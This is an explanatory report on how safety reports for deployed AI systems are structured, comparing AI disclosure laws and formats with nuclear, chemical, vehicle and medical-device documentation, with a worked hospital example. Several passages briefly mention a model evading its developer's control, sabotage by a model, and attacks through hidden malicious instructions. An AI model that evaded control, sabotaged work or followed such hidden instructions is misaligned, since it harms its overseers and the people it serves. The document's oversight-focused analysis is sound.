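# Safety Reports for Deployed AI Systems: Structure, Content and the Documentation of Operating Environments

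## What a safety report for a deployed AI system is, and who requires one

A safety report for a deployed AI system states and supports claims about the system's safety in use. It covers what the system is, who uses it and where, what could go wrong, how likely and how severe that would be, the limits within which the conclusions hold, and how the system is monitored once it is running. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants wrote such documents decades before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI developers and users have not settled on a name for these reports. One company publishes a "system card", another gives a regulator "technical documentation", and a hospital keeps a "safety case", but the contents overlap.

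The first reader of a safety report is whoever decides whether to deploy the system. Other readers are the people who will use it and need to know when to distrust it, the regulator who checks on it, and outsiders who want to test the report's claims. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of the most powerful AI models to provide information relevant to each of these readers. Larger developers must describe how they review their risk assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. At release, all covered developers must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and the larger ones must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services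 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

These readers do not all get the same text. The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public never sees them. A developer may also redact anything in the published documents that would expose trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity or endanger the public, so the public often reads an edited version. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years.

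### Hazard, harm and risk

Ice on the steps outside an office is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. The harm is the injury someone suffers in a fall. Severity is how bad that injury is, from a bruise to a broken hip, and likelihood is the chance of it happening over a stated period or number of uses. Exposure is how much people, property or other systems come into contact with the hazard, which here is the number of people who climb the steps while they are icy. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk in much the same way.

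Suppose 300 people a day use the steps on the 60 icy days of a winter, one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall, and one fall in 20 breaks a bone. That makes 18,000 crossings, 18 falls and about one broken bone. If the office locks that entrance, the ice is just as slippery, but nobody walks on it, so the risk disappears. If the caretaker spreads salt instead and prevents two falls in three, six falls a winter remain. Those six are the residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards are in place.

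The risk from the same steps can be stated as a rate ("one in 1,000") or as a total over time ("18 a winter"), and the two leave very different impressions. AI developers usually report test results as a failure rate per question or per task. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system also needs the expected total, which depends on how many people will use the system and for what. The model's developer often has no way of knowing that.

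### Why a system is more than its model

A language model on its own turns text into more text. A deployed system also includes written instructions that set the model's task and tone, tools through which it can search records or send messages, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and people who read and act on its output. Each of these can remove a hazard or add one. For example, giving a model a search tool for patient records it could not otherwise access makes it possible for the model to leak them.

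In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' messages. The service is for adults, works in English and Spanish, and handles 20,000 messages a day. A clinician reads and approves every draft before it goes out. About 0.5% of the messages, or 100 a day, describe an emergency, sometimes in passing, as when a patient asks about a repeat prescription and mentions chest pain at the end. The assistant misses 2% of these emergencies, or two a day, and the clinician catches 90% of the misses.

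20,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2 a day, or 73 a year

So 73 times a year, a patient with an emergency gets a reply that treats it as routine. This figure counts missed emergencies, not deaths or injuries, because some of those patients will call an ambulance anyway. The severity of the outcomes has to be estimated separately.

Testing the model alone on a good set of sample messages could supply only the 2% in that calculation. The number of emergencies comes from the messages the hospital receives. The 90% catch rate depends on how carefully clinicians read the drafts, which depends on how many they face in an hour and how much they trust them. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the yearly figure would double to 146 even if the model stayed the same. If the group opened the service to children, the 2% might no longer hold.

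An assistant like this usually involves at least two organisations besides the hospital. One developed the underlying language model, and another built the assistant on top of it and sells it. EU law calls the second company the provider, and the hospital group that uses the product in its own work the deployer. None of them can write the whole safety report alone, because the model's developer knows the training and the tests, the provider knows the instructions and filters, and only the hospital knows its patients and staffing. This division of knowledge explains much of the variety in the documents below.

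### The kinds of document

The model card is the oldest of the AI documents. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a short sheet to accompany a trained model, listing its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. If a face-analysis model did well on average but badly on darker-skinned women, the card would record that. Developers still publish model cards, though the name now covers anything from a paragraph to a long report.

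A system card is a document that large AI developers publish with a new model. It consists mostly of test results and descriptions of safeguards. The "system" is the model plus the developer's own safeguards, as shipped, so the card usually covers less than a reader would expect from its name. If a hospital deploys the model, the card does not and could not cover the hospital's instructions, record search and clinicians.

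Technical documentation is the file a provider keeps to show the authorities that a product meets the legal requirements. It is a standard part of European product law, and the public usually cannot read it. Instructions for use are written by the provider for the deployer. Like the leaflet in a box of medicine, they cover what the product is for, how accurate it is, what a person must supervise and when not to use it. For the invented assistant, the instructions would need to state that a clinician must approve each draft, because the safety of the arrangement depends on that approval.

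A periodic risk report covers the same questions at fixed intervals, whether or not anything new has been released. The quarterly summaries under SB 53 are one example. Another is the periodic safety update report, which makers of medical devices in the EU have long written for all but the lowest risk class.

A safety case is a safety report in the form of an argument. It opens with a claim, for instance that the assistant is safe enough for adult patients who write in English or Spanish as long as a clinician approves every draft, and then gives the reasons and evidence for it. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In England, two health service standards apply the same idea in hospitals, DCB0129 for suppliers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The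 author of a safety case has to commit to a conclusion, whereas a system card can list accurate test results and leave readers to work out whether the system is safe enough. Critics of a safety case can also point to the step in the argument that fails.

### Who must write what at the end of 2026

In the United States, the most specific duties come from three states, all of which target the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has over $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted the same two thresholds in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, dates the final version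 to 27 March 2026 and describes it as closer to California's law than the earlier text was, though markedly different in other respects.

According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York law requires every frontier developer to provide a basic transparency report with a new model. Only large frontier developers must also register, publish a safety framework and submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A safety framework is a company's standing account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, regardless of which model it is releasing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* presents the law as one for large developers, but the National Law Review's account is the better guide because it examines each duty separately. Illinois' SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers.

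In the EU, the AI Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal class that includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, as well as AI inside certain products that already need safety approval. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

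| Rule | Who writes | What they must write | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Technical documentation, instructions for use, a plan for monitoring after deployment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model; for the most capable models, also risk assessments | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
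| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; more for large ones | Transparency report with each new model; from large developers also a public framework, summaries of risk assessments and three-monthly reports on internal use | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more for large ones | Much as in California, plus registration and a disclosure statement from large developers | 1 January 2027 |
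| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent compliance audits | Start of 2027 |
| Medical devices, EU and US | Manufacturers | Technical documentation (EU) or, for most devices above the lowest risk class, a submission before sale (US), with the analysis of risks; periodic safety reports in the EU | In force |
| Self-driving vehicles, EU and California | Manufacturers | A safety file for type approval (EU) or a permit application (California), with the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself | In force |

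Each of these laws also prescribes headings, and most set deadlines for reporting incidents. They differ most in the kinds of harm they cover. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

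The invented hospital assistant could miss 73 emergencies every year without coming close to meeting that definition, because each miss is a separate incident with one patient. Buying an AI application also does not by itself make the hospital a developer under New York's law, as The National Law Review points out. Medical device law does cover harm to individual patients, but whether it applies depends largely on how the provider describes the assistant's purpose. Software that sorts patients by urgency is more likely to count as a medical device than software that only words replies politely, and in the EU it could also be high-risk under the AI Act. Either way, the duties fall mainly on the provider. At the end of 2026, none of the rules in the table requires the hospital group, as deployer, to write a full safety report of its own. It would write one to inform its own decision, or because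 an insurer or a national health service asked for it.

Even the frontier developers that must publish a framework decide much of its content themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define their thresholds for dangerous capability, but lets them choose the thresholds.

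California may tighten its AI safety rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they govern who may carry out an audit, for example by barring auditors from judging their own earlier work, but do not require developers to be audited. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go further, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* traces to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, and independent testing would become compulsory throughout training,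 development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News adds that licensed verification bodies would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the plan also includes a proposal for the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer hire their own. The article also quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they examine. That pressure is a reason to ask who chose the reviewer when a safety report includes an outside review.

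The table remains accurate for now. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and members cannot introduce bills until 7 December 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The proposals deal only with catastrophic risk, so they would change the California row but would not protect the hospital's patients. A smaller change could come sooner, because SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

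### How rarely some developers publish

Publication can be very rare where no law requires it. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the companies released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026, of which 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to that specific model. For nine of these 31, or 1.1% of all 857, the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, and the remaining 13 fit neither description.

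Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), from an Arabic-language news site, gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers reviewed the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models. They accepted numbers or substantive findings on matters such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and dangerous capabilities, but not a general statement that a company had tested its model. DeepSeek's public description of how it trains models includes such a statement, which would not count under this rule.

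The researchers also did not count a main model's results towards its other sizes and versions. That is sound in principle, since a smaller version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly, published all the results and then released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and split their versions differently.

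The count also doesn't measure how much testing companies did, since they may have run tests and kept the results to themselves. For example, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety evaluations in the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model, but acknowledged that the company might have done them without telling anyone. An outside reader can't tell which happened, and has nothing to check in either case.

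SemiAnalysis gave no figure for US developers comparable to the 3.6%. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches, but a fair comparison would have to count all their smaller versions and research models by the same strict rule, which would probably make their share look less impressive too. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results across cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks, a narrower finding that depends less on how models are counted. The firm said China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess or publish risks according to what a model can do.

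## Choosing the structure of the report

The author of a safety report can either fill in prescribed headings or open with a claim that the system is safe enough and then defend it. Chemical suppliers use prescribed headings, while manufacturers of self-driving vehicles who follow UL 4600, a US standard, defend a claim. Operators of nuclear plants do some of both. Most AI formats are closer to lists of headings, though a few now also require an argument.

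### Headings or an argument

Fixed headings make reports easy to compare. A warehouse manager who has read one safety data sheet, the document that suppliers provide with hazardous chemicals, knows where to find the first-aid advice in the next one. Fixed headings also show where information is missing. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sets rules for these sheets in *Appendix D to §1910.1200*, under which a supplier that has no relevant information for a subheading must say so.

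But a list of headings covers only the hazards its writers knew about and, unlike a safety case, does not commit the supplier to a conclusion.

Recent AI safety cases are often divided into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

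Four smaller claims could support the main claim that the invented hospital assistant is safe enough for its patients:

- The assistant misses few emergencies. The evidence is a test on sample messages in which clinicians had marked the emergencies, and the assistant missed 2% of them.
- Clinicians catch most of the misses. The evidence is a trial under normal working conditions, in which they caught 90%.
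- The remaining misses are acceptable. The argument multiplies the two rates by the number of emergencies to reach 73 a year, and compares the result with a limit the hospital group set beforehand.
- The group would notice if any of these figures got worse. The evidence is its monitoring plan.

The weakest step is probably the multiplication. The 90% catch rate has to hold for the drafts in which the assistant missed an emergency. Those are likely to be hard cases, such as those with chest pain mentioned in the last line, and a clinician may overlook them for the same reason the assistant did. If the group measured the catch rate by planting obvious errors, the real rate could be much lower. Under fixed headings, the group would not have to justify multiplying the two figures, because the 2% would appear under "performance" and the 90% under "human oversight", perhaps thirty pages apart.

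Arguments are harder to write than lists, and they are hard to compare because each author chooses the claim and the reasoning for it. Authors are also tempted to argue for what they already believe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry of 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the document as paperwork and missed the hazard that led to the fire.

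AI also makes safety cases harder to write. Classical safety cases cover a stable design with specified parts and software that stays fixed after certification. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the instructions and tools around it. The company that owns the model may also update it without telling the organisation that wrote the safety case. Lee and colleagues acknowledge, however, that older safety cases already dealt with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift.

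Its remedy is to argue separately for each update that the system remains acceptably safe afterwards. The evidence is a change procedure that allows a return to the old version, a comparison between the two versions, and indicators that stay within preset limits during operation. For the hospital group, this means putting a version and a date on every piece of evidence. The 2% figure applies to one version of the model and is no longer valid once the supplier replaces that version.

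### Five older formats and their order of contents

**Nuclear plants.** The operator of a nuclear plant writes a safety analysis report to obtain its licence. *Format and Content of the Safety Analysis Report for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that replaced a 2004 version, recommends 21 chapters. The first three are an introduction, the characteristics of the site, and the safety objectives and design rules. Chapters 4 to 10 cover the plant itself: reactor, coolant system, engineered safety features, instrumentation and control, electrical power, auxiliary systems and buildings, and steam and power conversion. The next chapters cover radioactive waste, radiation protection, conduct of operations, and construction and commissioning.

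The operator does not present the safety analysis until chapter 15, then uses it to set operational limits and conditions in chapter 16. The last five chapters cover management for safety, human factors engineering, emergency preparedness, environmental aspects and decommissioning.

The operator therefore has to describe the site before the reactor. The guide has 41 numbered paragraphs on site characteristics, 39 on human factors engineering and only 10 on the reactor, although the reactor's cooling and control systems have their own chapters. Documents about AI models, by contrast, usually have long chapters on the model and little on where people will use it.

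Operators also typically write the report in stages: an initial version for approval of the site, a preliminary one for construction, a pre-operational one for commissioning and operation, and a final one that they update while the plant runs. Each new version must explain and justify any significant departure from the earlier safety considerations. An operator that has not yet chosen a reactor can base the initial report on a "bounding case", which uses the parameter values with the highest impact on the environment. Similarly, a hospital group that has not yet chosen a supplier could base its initial report on the worst miss rate among the candidates.

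The IAEA leaves the operator and regulator to agree on the final structure, and does not expect anyone to follow the 21 chapters word for word. It is stricter about keeping the report current. An IAEA safety officer said when the guide came out that any design change during construction, commissioning or operation has to go into the report, including changes that affect how people and equipment work together.

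**Chemicals.** The safety data sheet has 16 headings, always in the same order:

1. Identification
2. Hazard identification
3. Composition and ingredients
4. First-aid measures
5. Fire-fighting measures
6. Accidental release measures
7. Handling and storage
8. Exposure controls and personal protection
9. Physical and chemical properties
10. Stability and reactivity
11. Toxicological information
12. Ecological information
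13. Disposal considerations
14. Transport information
15. Regulatory information
16. Other information

OSHA's archived page *Recommended Format for Material Safety Data Sheets (MSDSs)* explains that this arrangement puts the information of greatest concern to workers at the beginning. For example, a worker with acid on their hand needs first-aid instructions before the acid's boiling point.

The supplier has to put the recommended use and any restrictions on use under the first heading of a safety data sheet, along with the product's name and an emergency telephone number. In the United States, headings 12 to 15 are optional under the workplace rule because other agencies regulate the subjects they cover. *Hazard Communication Safety Data Sheets*, a short guide from OSHA, lists the date of preparation or last revision under heading 16.

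The 16 headings come from the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System for classifying and labelling chemicals. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) reports that the system's 11th revised edition appeared on 12 September 2025. The US rule still follows an older edition. A data sheet describes what the substance can do and how to handle it, but the employer has to find out how much of it reaches the workers in a particular warehouse.

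**Automated vehicles.** UL 4600, whose third edition dates from March 2023, requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives itself. The standard does not prescribe a table of contents for the safety case, but its sections set out what the case must cover. They begin with the safety case and its arguments, risk assessment, interaction with people and other road users, autonomy functions, engineering processes, dependability, data and networking, and testing. The later sections cover software tools and bought-in components, lifecycle concerns, maintenance, safety performance indicators (measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case), and assessment.

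Each section of UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts, many of them drawn from known pitfalls. Some prompts are compulsory, and for others the manufacturer must either address the prompt or explain why it does not apply. This combines the completeness of a checklist with the reasoning of an argument. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a number of accident-free test miles, so the manufacturer must justify its own. The manufacturer must also define the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work properly, and show what happens when the vehicle leaves it.

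In England, DCB0129 requires the supplier of a health IT system to produce a clinical safety case report. Version 4.2 of the standard dates from 2018, and NHS England has since started reviewing it. The accompanying guidance suggests this order for the report: introduction, system definition, clinical risk management system, risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk control, hazard log, test issues, summary safety statement, quality assurance and approval, and configuration management.

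Under "test issues", the supplier has to list the remaining known faults and judge how they could affect a patient. It must then state a conclusion in the summary safety statement. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, approves the report. This puts a named person's professional standing behind the report, which none of the AI formats below does.

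ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) requires a risk management file for medical devices. The file can be an index to records kept elsewhere, and it follows the order of the process. The manufacturer plans the work and names who is responsible for it, analyses risks from the intended use and foreseeable misuse, evaluates and controls each risk, and then judges the overall residual risk. The file ends with a review before release and the information collected during production and use.

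A reader must be able to trace every hazard from its analysis to the safeguard and the remaining risk. The manufacturer must also consider whether a safeguard creates new risks. In the hospital example, requiring a clinician's approval reduces the danger from a bad draft, but it could also leave urgent replies waiting in a queue.

### The AI formats

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what belongs in the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Its nine points are:

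1. A general description of the system
2. Its elements and how the provider developed it
3. Its monitoring, functioning and control
4. Why the performance metrics are appropriate
5. The risk management system
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifetime
7. The technical standards applied
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity
9. The plan for monitoring after sale

Annex IV is the AI format closest to a medical device file, and the only one that routinely covers a finished system. It requires the provider to state the system's intended purpose, its performance limits, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and any foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider does not have to estimate how many people will encounter those outcomes.

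The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains the most detailed format for AI safety reports. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting, wrote *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* for providers of the most advanced models. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Before launching such a model, a company that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office.

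The Model Report starts with the model's design, capabilities, expected uses and versions, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model). The company must then justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. The rest of the report covers the risk analysis, the test results, the safety and security measures and their limitations, outside evaluators' reports, and any developments that change the wider risk landscape.

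Two of the Model Report's requirements are unusually strict. The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results instead of relying on a score. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. If the company needs more time, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide its reasons for proceeding and the information on the wider landscape on time. The Code thus combines fixed headings with an argument for proceeding.

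The Code applies only to models, but its drafters wanted companies to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software that others will build the model into. The Model Report has a field for assumptions about such uses and the uncertainty around them.

California's SB 53 requires far less. Every frontier developer must publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The hospital group could use such a report to confirm that the model supports Spanish, but not to find out whether it misses more emergencies in Spanish than in English.

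Developers may include these fields in a system card, which has no standard structure. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, finds that cards usually cover the system's intended use, model and data, measured performance, limitations and known biases. Beyond that, they differ widely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards report safety tests of new models, including testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards. Meta's 22 cards explain to general readers, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Microsoft publishes similar information in documents it calls "transparency notes", and Google favours model cards.

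Large developers' cards are mostly organized by test. One chapter reports how the model did when testers tried to extract forbidden content, another how often it made things up, and a third how it handled malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A reader who wants to know how someone might misuse the model to attack a hospital network has to gather the relevant results from several chapters and guess how they combine.

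Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, are organized by threat instead. For each threat, such as help with a biological weapon or sabotage by the model itself, a report describes in one place what the models can do, which safeguards apply and how much risk Anthropic thinks remains. This structure is closer to a safety case and makes the report much easier to disagree with. However, the reports cover catastrophic threats, so a hospital would find nothing in them about risks such as a model overlooking a patient's chest pain.

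### Old and new formats side by side

In the table below, "yes" means the format calls for the item directly, "part" means it covers the item incompletely or leaves it to a related document, and "no" means an author can comply without mentioning it. "Environment" covers the users, inputs, connected tools, oversight and places of use. "Sign-off" means a named person or body approves the report or accepts the risk. Since system cards and Risk Reports follow no external standard, their rows describe typical practice.

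| Format | System | Environment | Hazards | Exposure | Limits | Residual risk | Monitoring | Change | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety analysis report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical safety data sheet | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | No |
| UL 4600 safety case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
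| DCB0129 safety case report | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 14971 file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, Model Report | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |
| SB 53 transparency report | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | No | Part | No |
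| System cards | Yes | No | Part | No | Part | Part | No | Part | No |
| Anthropic Risk Reports | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part |

Exposure is the largest gap in the AI formats. None of them directly requires the author to state how many people will encounter a hazard, or how often. They also cover the operating environment incompletely at best. The Model Report's field for assumptions about use comes closest, but a developer could fill it in with a few general paragraphs.

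Sign-off is also weak. The declaration of conformity under Annex IV is signed, but it certifies that the product meets the law. A clinical safety officer's approval concerns the risk to patients. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to go ahead, but it need not name anyone who accepted the risk.

Much of this follows from who writes each document. The operator of a nuclear plant knows the site, but a model's developer seldom knows its customers' workplaces. Suppliers also write chemical data sheets, which have some of the same gaps. Employers fill those gaps with their own workplace assessments, and the deployer of an AI system would have to do the same.

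The AI formats are ahead of older ones in some respects. The Model Report goes further than DCB0129's headings by including the conditions that would undermine its own conclusion. Few older formats require random samples of raw test output.

### Two proposed templates and how their authors tested them

Several research groups have tried to turn these requirements into forms that a team can fill in. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers free templates for the EU AI Act's technical documentation. It has separate templates for data, models and applications, so the people responsible for each can maintain their own document and refer to the others.

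The data template covers a dataset's origin, processing, versions, access rules and security. The model template covers purpose, architecture, test results, bias and explainability. The application template is the most relevant to a deployed system. It starts with the system's purpose, users, risk class and functions, then covers deployment, monitoring over the system's lifetime, risks and incidents, testing, and human oversight.

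Lucaj and colleagues filled in each template for a real or realistic case. The data example was a set of skin-tone labels for customers' photographs. An online fashion retailer had used the labels to check whether its clothing-size software was fair. The completed template made it easy to see that most of the customers had light skin. The application example was a system that watches construction sites for unsafe behaviour.

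The model example was a program that cuts customers' silhouettes out of photographs. Its accuracy did not differ by gender or skin tone, but it did differ measurably by body shape. Even for the shapes it handled worst, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure, so a reader of the model document alone could easily have concluded that there was no problem. The documentation still advised developers to test the whole sizing system, because small errors can grow as they pass through its other parts.

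The researchers also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, and two legal academics among them. Eight worried about duplicating information across the three documents, so the application template now marks in colour what its author should take from the other two. Seven thought the templates could overwhelm someone with a narrow task. Thirteen did not know what the AI Act required them to document. One developer objected that inappropriate uses are hard to predict, which is a fair objection to any form that asks for them.

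These tests show that people can fill in the templates and that the answers can be informative, but not that the result would satisfy a regulator or that a team using TechOps would find more hazards than one without it. The paper warns that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and that organisations may struggle to maintain it.

Lee and colleagues built their template from a review of 112 studies. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into patterns for recurring problems. One pattern, for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong, uses the claim that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one.

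They tried this pattern on a pilot system for evaluating companies' bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers normally score each bid. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring rules without any training on past decisions. On 200 synthetic bids, the two humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments, and the human and the AI in 2.8%. The paper concludes that the AI can safely replace one reviewer, since the rate is slightly lower than with two humans and below a limit of 5%.

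The example shows how the template works, but the argument has weak points. If the study simply counted each bid as consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% of 200 bids is between five and six bids, and the difference between the pairs is less than half a bid, which chance alone could easily produce. The usual 95% range around 2.8% would run from about 1% to 6%, and its upper end is above the limit. The study may have used a finer measure, which would narrow the range.

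The case study also compares the 5% limit with the new rate itself, although the method defines it as a tolerance for the difference between the old and new arrangements. Applied to the difference, the limit would have allowed an inconsistency rate of 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate.

The larger problem is that consistent judgments can still be wrong, as when two reviewers share a prejudice against small suppliers. The claim also covers safety and fairness, but the only figures in the argument concern inconsistency. Because the argument is explicit, a reader can find these problems in a few pages.

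The hospital group should not copy this pattern for missed emergencies, because the assistant and the clinician would still agree if both overlooked the chest pain. Clinicians can usually tell afterwards whether a patient's message described an emergency, so the group can count actual misses.

### A table of contents for the hospital assistant

The outline below keeps fixed headings so that the group can compare reports on different AI systems. It opens with a claim that the rest of the report has to support. The middle column summarizes the content.

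| Heading | What the hospital group would write | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety claim and conclusion | Safe enough for adults, in English and Spanish, with a clinician approving every draft | DCB0129, summary safety statement |
| 2. The system and its versions | Model, instructions, filters and record search, each with a version and supplier | Annex IV, point 1 |
| 3. Operating environment | Patients, clinicians, workload, connected systems | Nuclear report, chapter 2; UL 4600, operational design domain |
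| 4. Intended use, misuse and restrictions | Drafting replies for adults; no sending without approval | ISO 14971, risk analysis; data sheet, heading 1 |
| 5. Hazard log | Missed emergencies, wrong advice, leaked records | DCB0129, hazard log |
| 6. Exposure | 20,000 messages a day, of which 100 describe an emergency | ISO 14971, risk analysis; nuclear report, chapter 12 |
| 7. Safeguards and the risks they add | Approval by a clinician, and the delays it may cause | ISO 14971, risk control |
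| 8. Argument and evidence | Why the 2% and the 90% hold, and why the group may multiply them | UL 4600, safety case and arguments |
| 9. Residual risk | 73 missed emergencies a year, with an estimate of the harm | ISO 14971, overall residual risk |
| 10. Limits and conditions | What would end the conclusion, such as a new model or the admission of children | Nuclear report, chapter 16; Model Report, reasons for proceeding |
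| 11. Monitoring | Misses, catch rate and workload, with a level that triggers action for each | UL 4600, safety performance indicators; Annex IV, point 9 |
| 12. Incidents and shutdown | Who can switch the assistant off, and how staff answer messages without it | Nuclear report, chapter 19 |
| 13. Changes | A dated log of what changed in the system and the report, and why | Model Report, updates; DCB0129, configuration management |
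| 14. Missing information | Everything the group asked for and did not get | Data sheet, rule on empty subheadings |
| 15. Approval | The name of the clinician who accepts the residual risk | DCB0129, approval |

The provider can supply most of heading 2 and part of headings 7 and 8. The group should refer to the provider's documents by version instead of copying them, for the reason eight of the TechOps interviewees gave. The group has to write headings 3, 6, 9 and 11 itself.

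For heading 15, the group could also borrow from the Code of Practice, which recommends that the executive who monitors risk management not also run the business that creates the risk. In the hospital, the clinician who signs should therefore not be the manager whose budget depends on the assistant's success.

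## Describing the system and its operating environment

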